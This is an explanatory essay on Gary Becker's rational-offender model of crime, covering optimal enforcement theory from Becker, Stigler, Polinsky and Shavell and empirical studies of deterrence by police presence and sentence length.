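# Gary Becker's economics of crime and the rational-offender model of deterrence

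## Becker's 1968 model of the offender's choice

The economics of crime treats law-breaking as a choice in which people weigh what they could gain against what they risk. Its modern form dates from *Crime and Punishment* (1968), an article by Gary Becker, then an economist at Columbia University. Becker asked how people decide whether to offend and how much a society should spend on stopping them. He answered the first question with the rational-offender model, in which a person offends when the expected utility of the offence is higher than that of the best alternative. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the person, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

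Punishment affects this choice through its probability and its severity. The probability, p, is the chance that an offence leads to detection, conviction and a sanction. The severity, f, is the size of that sanction, expressed as the sum of money the offender would find equally bad. Their product, pf, is the expected sanction, or the average cost of punishment per offence. Becker wanted one analysis to cover offences as different as murder, robbery, tax evasion and traffic violations. Economists have since applied it to minimum-wage laws, clean-air acts and insider trading, and the US Sentencing Commission has drawn on it in writing rules for federal judges.

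### Forerunners

The idea is much older than Becker's article. Draper (2009), in *Punishment, Proportionality, and the Economic Analysis of Crime*, finds a version in Thomas Hobbes, who held that a hurt smaller than the benefit of the transgression did not count as punishment. A century later, Cesare Beccaria made the idea a rule for legislators. In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), he held that a punishment is sufficient when its evil exceeds the good the offender expects from the crime, and he included the certainty of the punishment and the loss of the expected gain in the calculation. He called anything harsher tyrannical. He also argued that "crimes are more effectually prevented by the certainty than the severity of punishment," because people dread even a small evil if they cannot escape it, while the hope of escape dulls their fear of a great one.

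Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, made the arithmetic more explicit in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He argued that the value of a punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence, and that a punishment must be more severe if it is less certain or more delayed. He answered the objection that passion does not calculate by saying that "all men calculate", some less exactly than others, and he would not exempt even a madman.

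Polinsky and Shavell (2008) write in *law, public enforcement of* that after Bentham the subject "lay essentially dormant" in economics until 1968. Becker guessed that economists had neglected the subject because they thought illegal activity too immoral to deserve systematic study. Other disciplines had meanwhile produced many theories of crime, and those Becker listed ranged from skull types and biological inheritance to family upbringing and disenchantment with society. Sociologists of the time also worked with anomie, a breakdown of the shared norms that restrain conduct, and with differential association, the idea that people learn crime from those they associate with.

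Becker (1996), in *The Economic Way of Looking at Behavior*, the printed text of his 1992 Nobel lecture, gave a less neutral account of the period. He wrote that most intellectuals of the 1950s and 1960s attributed crime to mental illness and social oppression and saw criminals as helpless victims, a view he opposed. In his 1968 article, he conceded that nearly all the rival theories agreed with him that a higher chance of conviction or a heavier punishment would reduce a person's offences, if perhaps only negligibly.

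In the lecture, Becker also describes how he came to the subject. Running late to examine a student in economic theory at Columbia, he had to choose between a paid parking lot and an illegal space on the street. He weighed the likelihood of a ticket and the size of the penalty against the price of the lot, parked on the street, and got no ticket. As he walked to the examination room, it occurred to him that the city had probably made a similar calculation when it decided how often to inspect parked cars and how much to fine their owners. He asked the student about this problem first, though he had not solved it himself. In Clement (2002), *Interview with Gary Becker*, he added that, as he remembered it, the student did not do well.

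### The choice and the supply of offences

The parking decision contains the whole model in miniature: a gain, a chance of punishment, a penalty and an alternative. Becker's central claim was that the same elements describe offenders in general. People become criminals "because their benefits and costs differ" from those of others, while their basic motivation is the same. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

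EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

Y is the offender's income from the offence, including the money equivalent of any non-monetary satisfactions. The offender goes unpunished and keeps Y with probability 1 − p, or is punished and left with Y − f with probability p. The function U converts these amounts into utility. The person compares the expected utility, EU, with the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else, and offends if EU is higher.

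Because f is a money equivalent, it can represent prison as well as fines. The cost of a prison term to the offender is the forgone earnings, discounted for delay, plus the value the person places on the lost freedom and consumption. A two-year sentence is therefore a larger f for someone who could earn a good wage outside. Becker measured p as the share of offences that end in conviction, but a person's choice can depend only on what that person believes. Eide (1997), in *Economics of Criminal Behavior*, a survey of the field, therefore defines p as the offender's subjective probability. If the police raise the conviction rate but potential offenders don't notice, the increase doesn't affect their decisions.

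A rise in p or f makes the offence less attractive. EU changes by U(Y − f) − U(Y) per unit increase in p, which is negative because the punished outcome is worse than the unpunished one. For a small rise in f, EU changes by −pU′(Y − f) per unit, where U′ is the extra utility from one more dollar. This is also negative. Both results assume only that people prefer more income to less.

From the single decision Becker moved to the number of offences a person commits in a given period:

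O = O(p, f, u).

Becker called u a "portmanteau variable" for everything else that affects the decision, including the income a person could earn legally or from other illegal activities, the frequency of nuisance arrests, and the person's willingness to break the law. It also includes the p and f for other offences, since offenders can switch between offences. Higher legal wages lower O through u, as does education that makes people more law-abiding. Adding up everyone's offences gives society's total supply of offences, which Becker wrote as a function of the average values of p, f and u. People differ in their gains and alternatives, so a slightly higher p deters only those who were nearly indifferent, and the total falls gradually.

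Becker's model thus includes upbringing, schooling and social norms as part of u, which he held constant while he varied p and f. The disagreement with the sociologists is over which variables deserve attention. Eide observes that economists of crime seldom study or even mention norms, whereas earlier criminologists often tried to explain how an environment shapes them.

Becker assumed that people look ahead and behave consistently over time. His approach does not require greed, nor does it require perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation, which he called caricatures of economic theory. In his Nobel lecture he wrote that people maximise welfare as they conceive it, "whether they be selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful, or masochistic", and that they do so with imperfect memory and limited powers of calculation. Many people refrain from profitable crimes that nobody would detect, because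 they think them wrong. If everyone were like that, he added, police and jails would be unnecessary.

Critics can object that a notion of welfare this broad fits any behaviour, since the analyst can always find some satisfaction that made an act worthwhile. Eide attributes to Becker the reply that the analyst must hold preferences fixed. If offences rise after a change in policing, the analyst has to explain the rise through p, f, income or opportunities, and cannot attribute it to a new taste for crime. The model's testable predictions are therefore mainly about how offences respond to changes, and much less about why any particular person offends.

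### Attitudes to risk

Raising either p or f deters offenders, but the two are not interchangeable, because people differ in their attitudes to risk. Doubling the fine and halving the chance of paying it leaves the expected sanction pf unchanged, but it makes the possible loss larger and less likely. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between a gamble and its average value for certain, a risk-averse person prefers the certain sum, and a risk-preferring person prefers the gamble.

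Take a person with $10,000 who can gain $800 by an offence and who keeps the gain even after a conviction, as in Becker's formula. Y is then $10,800. Under regime A the probability of punishment is 0.25 and the fine is $4,000. Under regime B the probability is only 0.10 but the fine is $10,000. The expected fine is $1,000 in both, and an offender ends up with $9,800 on average in both. Three different utility functions, where W is the person's wealth, give three different decisions:

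| Attitude to risk | Utility of not offending | Offending under A | Offending under B | Regimes that deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, U = W | 10,000 | 9,800 | 9,800 | Both, equally |
| Averse, U = √W | 100 | 98.6 | 96.4 | Both, B more strongly |
| Preferring, U = W² | 100 million | 99.0 million | 105.0 million | Only A |

The second person dislikes the one-in-ten chance of being left with $800 so much that offending under B is worth the same to them as a certain $9,285, compared with $9,714 under A. The third person cares more about the nine-in-ten chance of keeping $10,800. For them, offending under B is worth the same as a certain $10,249, so the heavier but rarer fine does not deter them.

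Becker proved the general result in a footnote. He compared the loss of expected utility from a one per cent rise in p with the loss from a one per cent rise in f. The first is larger whenever

[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f).

The left side of the inequality is the average utility of a dollar between the punished and unpunished outcomes, and the right side is the utility of a dollar at the punished outcome. For a risk-averse person, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so the right side is larger and a rise in f deters more than a rise in p. For a risk-preferring person, each extra dollar adds more utility, so the left side is larger and a rise in p deters more. For a risk-neutral person, the two sides are equal.

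### From certainty to a taste for risk

Becker then used evidence about deterrence to infer offenders' attitudes to risk. People with judicial experience commonly said, as Beccaria had, that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and early estimates for seven American felonies suggested the same. In Becker's model, this can happen only if offenders prefer risk. He concluded that, on balance, they do, at least over the range of punishments they face.

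Becker's second conclusion was that whether crime pays depends on offenders' attitudes to risk. Risky activities must offer higher average incomes if the people at the margin of entering them dislike risk, and can offer lower ones if those people like it. In the example, the risk-preferring person offends under regime B despite losing $200 on average. The risk-averse person would offend under B only for a gain of at least about $1,430, which would leave an average profit of about $430. If offenders like risk, then at the margin "crime does not pay", in the sense that they earn less in real terms than they could in safer legal work. Becker stressed that this is not directly a measure of police efficiency, though he went on to argue that a society minimising its total losses from crime would usually choose p and f in the range where crime does not pay.

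Becker set out to show that offenders differ from other people in their benefits and costs, but he ended up inferring that offenders like risk, while most people do not. Mungan and Klick (2016), in *Identifying Criminals' Risk Preferences*, report that scholars of law and economics have found this disturbing. The conflict is smaller if people who like risk tend to enter risky occupations, legal or not, but then a difference in tastes still explains part of why some people commit crimes.

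A better way to avoid Becker's conclusion is to drop his assumption that a convicted offender keeps the gain. In 1973 Brown and Reynolds rewrote the formula so that conviction leaves a person with present wealth minus the penalty, and Becker's conclusion no longer followed. Klick and Mungan (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts and Implied Risk Preferences*, showed that losing only part of the gain is enough. A higher p then makes both the penalty and the loss of the gain more likely, while a higher penalty doesn't change the chance of losing the gain.

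Suppose the person in the example must hand back the $800 on conviction. Under regime A, a one per cent rise in p then costs an offender $12 on average and a one per cent rise in the fine costs $10, so even a risk-neutral person responds more to certainty. The risk-averse person with U = √W also responds slightly more to certainty, since expected utility falls by 0.066 when p rises and by 0.065 when the fine rises. Without forfeiture, this person responded more to the fine, and the falls were 0.054 for p and 0.061 for the fine. Failed attempts can have a similar effect to forfeiture, since a burglar who flees empty-handed has no gain to keep. But Klick and Mungan found that this works only if the measures that raise the chance of punishment also make offences more likely to fail.

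Mungan and Klick (2015), in *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences*, showed that offenders who discount the future can respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, even when they are risk-averse. The last year of a long sentence is far away, so a sentence that is ten per cent longer feels less than ten per cent worse today, while a ten per cent higher chance of serving it raises the expected punishment by the full ten per cent. Stigma also makes certainty matter more, because much of it comes with conviction, whatever the sentence. Poverty has the same effect, because raising a fine changes nothing once it exceeds everything an offender owns.

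Becker's theorem still holds in the cases of forfeiture, discounting, stigma and poverty if f means everything the offender loses by being convicted. The weak step is treating the official penalty as f. Raising the fine or the sentence by one per cent raises that total loss by less than one per cent, so severity appears to deter less than it does, and a risk-averse offender can appear to be risk-seeking. Beccaria included the loss of the expected advantage in his calculation from the beginning, so his maxim about certainty can be true of offenders who dislike risk as much as anyone else.

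## How much to enforce: Becker, Stigler, Polinsky and Shavell

The rational-offender model predicts how people respond to p and f, but it doesn't determine what p and f should be, which was the main question of Becker's article. He also put this question in a form he admitted was strange, asking how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders should go unpunished.

If deterrence were the only aim, a society could raise p close to 1 and f above any offender's gain, and offences would almost disappear. But policing and punishment cost money. In 1965 American governments spent over $4 billion on police, criminal courts and corrections. Becker therefore looked for the p and f that minimise the total loss from crime and from fighting it:

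L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO.

D(O) is the net harm from O offences, meaning the harm to everyone else minus the offenders' gain. C(p, O) is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, which rises with p and O. The last term is the social cost of punishment. Society punishes pO offences, each punishment costs the offender f, and b converts the offender's loss into a loss for society as a whole. A fine only moves money from the offender to the public, so b is close to 0. For prison, b is above 1 because nobody gains what the prisoner loses and taxpayers also pay for guards and buildings.

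### The conditions for the best p and f

The best f is the one at which a small change in f no longer reduces L. Write O_f for the change in offences per unit rise in f (a negative number), D′ for the net harm of one more offence, and C′ for what that offence adds to the cost of catching and convicting. Setting the derivative of L to zero gives

(D′ + C′ + bpf)O_f + bpO = 0.

Now divide by O_f and use the elasticity ε_f = −(f/O)O_f, the percentage fall in offences for a one per cent rise in f:

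D′ + C′ = −bpf(1 − 1/ε_f).

The left side is the cost of one more offence resulting from more lenient punishment. The right side is the saving on punishment for each extra offence. Suppose there are 1,000 offences a year, p is 0.2, f is $20,000 and b is 1.5, so that punishment costs society $6 million. If ε_f is 0.5, a one per cent cut in f leads to five more offences and reduces the punishment bill by about $30,000, or $6,000 per extra offence. The cut is worth making if an extra offence costs less than $6,000 in net harm and police work. If the elasticity were above 1, a cut in f would lead to so many extra offences that the punishment bill would rise, so the best f lies where the elasticity is below 1.

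The condition for p has one more term:

D′ + C′ + C_p/O_p = −bpf(1 − 1/ε_p).

C_p is the cost of raising p by one unit, and O_p is the resulting change in offences. The ratio C_p/O_p is negative because lowering p enough to allow one more offence also saves money on police and courts. Both conditions can hold only if ε_p is larger than ε_f, so at the optimum offences respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. In Becker's model this happens only when offenders like risk, which is why he thought good policy would keep crime in the range where it does not pay.

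The best number of offences is usually above zero, because preventing the last few would cost more than the harm they do. Even if enforcement were free, the optimum would be at D′ = 0, where the harm from one more offence equals the offender's gain. This optimum would be zero offences only if every offence did more harm than the offender gained from it.

A more harmful offence has a higher D′, which raises both the best p and the best f. Becker found this pattern in American figures for 1960. Courts convicted someone for 58 per cent of known murders, and murderers in state prisons served about ten years. For burglary, the figures were 13 per cent and about two years. Bentham's rule that a less certain punishment should be more severe holds if p is fixed, but when a society can choose both p and f, the two often rise and fall together.

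### The case for fines

When b is zero, the right side of both conditions is zero, so the elasticities drop out. A court setting a fine then needs to know the harm and the enforcement costs, but not how strongly offenders respond to punishment. Becker suggested that this is why economists who write about pollution hardly ever mention motive or intent, while criminal lawyers always do. Intent, sanity and age are rough signs of how much a threat will influence someone, and they matter when the punishment itself is costly to society.

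Becker wanted fines wherever offenders could pay them. If catching offenders cost nothing and p were 1, the best fine would equal the marginal harm, H′(O). If catching them were costly but p were still 1, the best fine would be H′(O) + C′. Such a fine compensates the rest of society for the marginal offence, much as damages do in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Becker accepted that much of criminal law would then become a law of "social torts", in which the public sues for public harm. An act would be criminal only if the offender could not pay for the damage. In antitrust cases, courts would no longer have to decide whether a restraint of trade was good or bad for the economy. They would fine firms for the harm, and firms would keep only the restraints that earned them more than the fine.

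Becker answered the complaint that fines put offences up for sale by arguing that every punishment is a price, and that six months in jail is the price of stealing a car, measured in time. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks theft is wrong even when the thief pays in full, because they don't share the aim of minimising social loss, L.

Becker conceded that fines cannot be enough for murder or rape, where the harm exceeds anything the offender owns, and that people too poor to pay would go to prison for offences that cost richer people only money. But he argued that because prison is expensive for society, the term should be short enough to hurt the offender less than the fine it replaces. New York law at the time allowed up to a year in jail or a fine of up to $1,000 for the more serious misdemeanours, and he thought the jail terms were too long relative to the fines.

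### Rare and severe punishment

Fines also lead to the most troublesome result in the theory. A. Mitchell Polinsky of Stanford and Steven Shavell of Harvard, who did much of the later work on optimal enforcement, illustrate it in *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998) with an offence that does $1,000 of harm. As in the earlier example, the authorities move from a $4,000 fine with a 25 per cent chance of being caught to a $10,000 fine with a 10 per cent chance. Risk-neutral people still face an expected fine of $1,000, so they behave as before, but the authorities need fewer police.

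Suppose 1,000 people could commit this offence, their gains are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and each percentage point of p costs $10,000. Both policies deter the 500 people who would gain less than $1,000, but the first costs $250,000 and the second $100,000. If people could pay a fine of $100,000, a p of one per cent would deter the same 500 people for $10,000.

The argument allows this process to continue until f reaches its maximum. Becker concluded that with risk-neutral offenders the loss is smallest when p is arbitrarily close to zero and f is correspondingly high. The result holds for prison too, because the expected punishment, and so the term bpfO, stays the same while C falls. He thought this helped explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of conviction. Cutting the police budget visibly saves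 money, and harsher sentences seem to make up for the cut.

The result does not hold if offenders like risk, as Becker inferred they do. He also pointed out that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. C then depends on f as well, and a higher f can make convictions so much harder to get that the saving disappears. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, note that larger fines can also raise enforcement costs because people will hide their assets and work harder to avoid detection. Hidden assets make a lower fine preferable. The effect of harder detection is ambiguous, since catching fewer people also saves the cost of fining them.

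### Marginal deterrence and the offender's gain

The Chicago economist Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay first published in 1970, argued that offenders' ability to choose between offences limits how severely the law should punish minor ones. If the law executes people for a minor assault and for murder alike, someone who has committed the assault has nothing more to lose by killing. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 "had just as well take $5,000". Stigler called the incentive to choose the lesser offence marginal deterrence. Beccaria and Bentham had already seen the point, but Becker's loss function leaves it out because it covers one offence at a time.

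Penalties must therefore rise with the seriousness of the offence, which they cannot do if all of them are at the maximum. The probability of punishment can rise too, as in Polinsky and Shavell's example of police who put more effort into finding kidnappers who kill their victims than those who do not. But a steep enough scale may need penalties for minor offences so low that they deter hardly anyone. This conflict disappears if the expected sanction equals the harm at every level. A polluter who does $100 of harm with each gallon, and expects to pay $100 for one gallon and $500 for five, has the right incentive for each additional gallon.

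Stigler also objected to subtracting offenders' gains from the harm. He asked what evidence there was that society values the pleasure of murder, rape or arson, and thought the cases where it might were too few and too capricious to limit punishment. Polinsky and Shavell answer that leaving out offenders' gains would not affect most of their conclusions, though more acts would then count as undesirable and the best sanctions and enforcement effort would be higher.

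The right amount of policing depends heavily on whether offenders' gains count, though the case for the highest possible fine does not. In the example with 1,000 people and a $10,000 fine, each extra percentage point of p adds $100 to the expected fine and deters 50 more people. If their gains count for nothing, this prevents $50,000 of harm at a cost of $10,000. The authorities should then raise p to 20 per cent, where the expected fine is $2,000 and nobody offends. Counting the gains seems reasonable for a driver who parks illegally in an emergency, but much less so for Stigler's examples.

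### Limited wealth and underdeterrence

A fine cannot exceed the offender's wealth. Polinsky and Shavell (1984) show in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* that the best fine for identical, risk-neutral people is therefore their entire wealth. The best probability of detection, p, then leaves the expected fine below the harm, so some people offend even though they gain less than the harm they cause.

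Suppose each of the 1,000 people owns $10,000 and their gains do count. At a p of 10 per cent, the expected fine equals the harm. If p falls to 9 per cent, 50 more people offend, each gaining between $900 and $1,000. Society loses an average of $50 on each of them, or $2,500 in all, but saves $10,000 on policing. If p falls to 8 per cent, society loses another $7,500 and saves another $10,000. A cut to 7 per cent would lose a further $12,500, more than the $10,000 saved, so the authorities should stop at 8 per cent, with an expected fine of $800 and 600 offences.

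The first small reduction in p causes little net loss because the people it no longer deters gain almost as much as the harm they do. The result therefore depends on counting offenders' gains, and Polinsky and Shavell note that if no gain ever exceeds the harm, it may be best to deter everyone. The result also depends on enforcement costs. If these rise with the number of offenders, lowering p may not save money.

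The rich should pay more than the poor for the same offence. If p is 10 per cent, someone who owns $4,000 faces an expected fine of at most $400, while someone who owns $10,000 can face the full $1,000. A millionaire should also pay $10,000, because a larger fine would deter acts that bring more gain than harm. Becker had argued that fines should depend on the harm and not on the offender's income, and the two views agree for everyone who can afford the right fine.

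Prison is justified only when the offender cannot pay a larger fine. If a court imposes a prison term on someone who could still pay more, it can shorten the term and raise the fine until the combined punishment is as unpleasant as before. Deterrence stays the same and prison costs fall. Even when the offender cannot pay more, the extra deterrence from prison must prevent enough harm to justify its cost.

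The argument for rare and severe punishment also does not always carry over to long prison sentences. If the first years in prison are the worst, because of stigma or brutal treatment, doubling a sentence less than doubles f. To maintain deterrence, the authorities must then cut p by less than half, so the average time served per offence rises, and the added prison costs may exceed the savings on police.

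### Risk-averse offenders

Severity deters risk-averse people more than probability does, so Becker thought the case for a tiny p was even stronger for them. But his L measures losses of income and leaves out the burden of bearing risk. Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, included that burden and showed that the best fine for risk-averse people is generally below the maximum.

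A risk-averse person with $10,000 and utility U = √W, where W is wealth, will commit an offence that gains them $2,000 even when facing a 25 per cent chance of a $4,000 fine. A $10,000 fine with a probability of about 7.8 per cent would leave the offender equally well off, but the expected fine would fall from $1,000 to about $775. The public would lose about $225 in revenue for each such offence because the offender bears more risk. If the higher fine saves less than that on police, the lower fine is better.

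### The fine for a given probability

Much police work detects several kinds of offence at once. An officer at the roadside may see littering, speeding and running a red light, so a society cannot lower the probability of detection, p, for littering alone. Because p is more or less fixed for any one offence, the best fine for a risk-neutral person is the harm divided by the probability, h/p, as long as the offender can pay it. If the harm is $1,000 and p is 25 per cent, the best fine is $4,000. Fines therefore rise with harm, as Stigler wanted, and only the most harmful offences call for the maximum fine.

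If imposing a fine costs the state k, the best fine becomes h/p + k. With k at $500, it is $4,500. The offender then expects to pay $1,125, which is $1,000 for the harm and $125 for the 25 per cent chance that the state will spend $500 on imposing the fine. Polinsky and Shavell show that the fine should not include costs that would arise anyway, such as an agency's routine tests of a lake's water, because one more polluter does not add to them.

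Courts also make mistakes. Let ε_A be the chance that a court acquits a guilty person who comes before it, and ε_C the chance that it convicts an innocent one. A guilty person expects to pay p(1 − ε_A)f and an innocent one pε_C f. Only the difference between the two deters, so a risk-neutral person offends when the gain g satisfies

g > (1 − ε_A − ε_C)pf.

If p is 25 per cent and the fine is $4,000, the expected fine with perfect courts is $1,000, which deters someone who would gain $800 from the offence. If courts instead acquit 20 per cent of the guilty and convict 5 per cent of the innocent, the expected fine is $800 for the guilty and $50 for the innocent. The difference of $750 is less than the person's gain, so it no longer deters them. Raising the difference back to $1,000 would take a fine of about $5,333.

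Wrongful convictions thus weaken deterrence as well as being unjust. Stigler made the same point when he warned against "overenforcement", noting that an agency could easily catch most of the guilty if nobody minded how many innocent people it charged. The argument for the highest fine still holds despite such errors if people are risk-neutral and p is adjustable. But if people are risk-averse, the errors are a further reason to lower the fine, because a large one also threatens those who obey the law. They often far outnumber the offenders, and Polinsky and Shavell conclude that sparing them this risk can justify a much lower fine.

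## What studies of human offenders have found

Becker's conclusions about offenders' taste for risk and about good policy both depend on how strongly offences respond to the probability of conviction (p) and the severity of punishment (f). He relied on early estimates by Smigel (1965) and Ehrlich (1967), who compared seven felonies, from larceny to murder, across American states. Becker reported that p had the larger effect and that both elasticities were generally below 1, so actual policy seemed to match his conditions for optimal enforcement.

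### Problems with the early comparisons

A comparison of states cannot show on its own that punishment reduces crime, because crime also affects enforcement. When offences rise faster than the police and courts can handle, a smaller share of them ends in conviction. High crime then lowers p, which can look like deterrence. Comparisons of police numbers can produce the opposite error, because cities with a lot of crime hire more officers, so police can seem to cause crime. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Do Police Reduce Crime*, cite a 1988 survey in which 18 of 22 papers found that more police were associated with more crime or made no difference.

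Poor records can also create the appearance of deterrence. Suppose two states each have 10,000 burglaries and 1,000 convictions, but victims report 8,000 burglaries in one state and 5,000 in the other. Official figures then show a p of 12.5 per cent in the first state and 20 per cent in the second. The second state seems to have less burglary because it convicts a larger share of burglars, although the true figures are identical in both states.

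National trends are just as hard to interpret. *Crime, Punishment, and the Market for Offenses* (Ehrlich, 1996) reports that the recorded rate of the seven felonies in the United States roughly tripled between 1960 and 1991, while the chance that such an offence led to state prison fell from 2.8 to 0.8 per cent. The average time served also fell, from 28 months to 24, so the expected prison time per offence dropped from about 24 days to about 6. Weaker punishment may have encouraged crime, as the model predicts, but the figures would look the same if crime had risen for other reasons and prison capacity had grown more slowly.

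Prison also reduces crime by incapacitation, because people cannot burgle houses while they are locked up. Becker noted this when he wrote that replacing fines with prison would reduce offences at least temporarily. If burglary falls after a state lengthens its sentences, the whole fall could come from keeping burglars in prison who would otherwise be out. The rational-offender model is about how free people respond to the threat of punishment, whereas incapacitation would work even on people who never think about punishment. To test the model, researchers needed events that changed p or f for reasons unrelated to crime, and they had to separate deterrence from incapacitation.

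### Police guards in Buenos Aires

On 18 July 1994 a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later the Argentine government ordered round-the-clock police protection for every Jewish and Muslim institution in the country. It chose the locations because of terrorism, not ordinary crime. Di Tella and Schargrodsky obtained car-theft records from April to December for 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods, including 37 blocks with a guarded building. They compared the change in thefts on those 37 blocks with the change on blocks more than two blocks from any guarded building.

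The guards reduced thefts by 0.081 per block per month, or 75 per cent of the average on the distant blocks. They also raised the police presence on a typical block from about 0.31 officers to 1, an increase of 223 per cent, so thefts fell by about 0.33 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in police. Incapacitation is an unlikely explanation, because imprisoning thieves would have lowered thefts on every block. Thefts also fell on the adjacent blocks in August, but this effect then disappeared. Di Tella and Schargrodsky suggest that thieves took time to realise that the guards never left their posts.

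The thieves may have moved, however. *Do Police Reduce Crime* (Donohue, Ho and Leahy, 2013) reanalysed the same data, separating the unguarded blocks within three blocks of a guarded building from those further away. It compared only blocks in the same neighbourhood with the same record of thefts before the attack. Thefts on the nearby blocks rose by 0.061 a month relative to the distant ones, while the guarded and distant blocks did not differ measurably. The lack of a measurable difference is only weak evidence against deterrence, because 15 of the 21 guarded blocks in the comparison had no thefts before the attack, so thefts there could not fall. Donohue and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. They add that the police may have taken officers away from unguarded streets, and that a parking ban near the guarded buildings may have moved some of the cars.

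Displacement would still support Becker's account of the individual decision. A thief who goes round the corner to avoid a guard is responding to p, and Becker's u includes the chance of punishment for other offences. But displacement matters a lot in deciding how much to enforce, because moving a theft does not reduce the harm to society. Guarding a block for a month cost about $3,400 in police wages and, even if no thefts moved, prevented the theft of about $680 worth of cars. The guards were not worth the money as protection against car theft alone, though they may have been as protection against terrorism.

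### Longer sentences

The largest estimated effect of severity comes from Italy, which released some 22,000 people, 36 per cent of its prisoners, on 1 August 2006. The pardon suspended up to three years of each sentence. Anyone who committed another serious offence within five years had to serve the suspended part on top of the new sentence. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different penalties for the same new offence, depending on how much time they had left to serve in August 2006.

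The economists Drago, Galbiati and Vertova used these differences to measure deterrence. Roodman (2017), in *Deterrence Is De Minimis*, part of a review for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, reports their finding that over seven months, each extra month of suspended sentence reduced the chance of returning to prison by 0.16 percentage points. This implies an elasticity of 0.74, which is larger than the elasticity for police in Buenos Aires. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one per cent more police need not raise p by one per cent, but the Italian result is evidence against the view that severity never matters. The main doubt is that people with longer suspended sentences had also spent less time in Italy's overcrowded prisons, and time there may have made people more likely to reoffend. Roodman nevertheless thinks that deterrence was the main cause.

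In Florida, penalties rise at the 18th birthday, when offenders move from the juvenile to the adult system, and little else about them changes that week. Lee and McCrary followed young people who had been arrested at least once by age 17 and looked at when they were next arrested. If harsher penalties deterred them, arrests should have dropped suddenly at 18, but Roodman reports that they did not. Hjalmarsson found much the same in a national survey that asked young people about their own offences. Only thefts of $50 or less fell noticeably at the age of criminal majority, and even that fall could easily have been chance.

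California's three-strikes law of 1994 threatened much longer sentences. A person with two convictions for serious or violent felonies, or "strikes", faced 25 years to life for any further felony, even a minor one. Helland and Tabarrok compared people with two strikes to people who had been tried for two such felonies but convicted of a lesser offence in one case. After release, those with two strikes were arrested about 15 per cent less often. Roodman calculates an elasticity of only 0.12, so a sentence ten per cent longer would reduce arrests by 1.2 per cent.

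Even this small effect may not be due to deterrence. Roodman reran the analysis with the original data and found that the people with two strikes had fewer earlier arrests, an average of 7.57 compared with 8.53 for the comparison group. The difference after release came mostly from drug offences. For the violent and property crimes in the FBI's national crime index, he found essentially no deterrence. It would be odd if the threat of life in prison stopped people from selling drugs but not from stealing, and Roodman thinks it more likely that the two groups differed from the start.

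Roodman reached a similar result when he re-examined Abrams's study of laws that add prison time for using a gun. These laws are useful for measuring deterrence because most of the offenders would have gone to prison anyway, so for the first year or so the added time keeps hardly anyone in prison who would otherwise be free. Abrams found that gun robberies fell after states passed such laws, with an elasticity of about 0.1. When Roodman used monthly figures, filled gaps in the data differently and doubled the share of the population covered, he could no longer distinguish the fall from a decline that had already begun. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Roodman replication* (2017), he writes that he re-examined eight studies, found significant problems in seven and substantially reinterpreted four.

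Three-strikes laws may also have caused killings. Marvell and Moody (2001) compared homicide rates across states and over time, and found that the laws were associated with 10–12 per cent more homicides in the short run and 23–29 per cent more in the long run. They suggest that a few criminals who already faced a very long sentence murdered victims and witnesses to avoid being identified. Stigler had warned about this failure of marginal deterrence. If they are right, some offenders do respond to severity, though not as legislators intended. The evidence is weaker than that from a natural experiment, however, because states choose when to pass such laws and may do so in response to violence.

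Reviews of the wider literature mostly agree that the evidence for deterrence is stronger for the certainty of punishment than for its severity. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) find considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to good legal jobs, but far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reaches the same view of certainty and severity in *Deterrence*. The result for jobs supports Becker's inclusion of legal income in u, the part of his model that gets the least attention in debates over punishment.

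These findings count against the argument that a society should save money by catching few offenders and punishing them harshly. In a 2010 review, Durlauf and Nagin tentatively concluded that shortening sentences and spending the savings on police could probably reduce crime at no extra cost.

### Why certainty can matter more

Becker would have taken this pattern as further evidence that offenders like risk, but Mungan and Klick showed that discounting the future can also produce it. Suppose each further year in prison counts 80 per cent as much as the one before. A five-year term then feels as bad as 3.36 years would without discounting, and a ten-year term as bad as 4.46. Doubling the sentence from five years to ten therefore makes it only 33 per cent worse, whereas doubling the probability of conviction doubles the expected sanction.

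The effect is stronger for very long sentences. At the same discount rate, a 25-year sentence feels like 4.98 years, only 12 per cent worse than a ten-year sentence. This could explain why California's law had so little effect, at least on people who already faced long terms.

If the first year in prison is also the worst and counts double in the example, a ten-year term is only 25 per cent worse than a five-year one. Polinsky and Shavell call people for whom each additional year matters less "risk preferring in imprisonment". The term can mislead, because these people need not enjoy gambling. With the 80 per cent discount factor, a 10 per cent chance of ten years is better than a 20 per cent chance of five, even for someone who would never accept an even bet with money.

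In his chapter, Nagin notes that delay always makes a fine easier to bear, but that a person may rationally want to get a prison term over with. Discounting may therefore not describe how every offender thinks about prison.

Another explanation starts from Eide's point that the p in an offender's decision is subjective. Tyler (2025), in a review of deterrence research, writes that perceived risk often differs widely from actual risk. For example, after Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967 made it a crime to drive with more than 0.08 per cent alcohol in the blood, deaths and serious injuries fell noticeably, especially on weekend nights, but soon began to return to their old level. H. Laurence Ross, whose book on drink-driving laws Roodman summarises, thought that publicity had led drivers to overestimate the risk of getting caught, and that they gradually learned how low it was. In 1970 the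 police gave one breath test for every two million vehicle miles.

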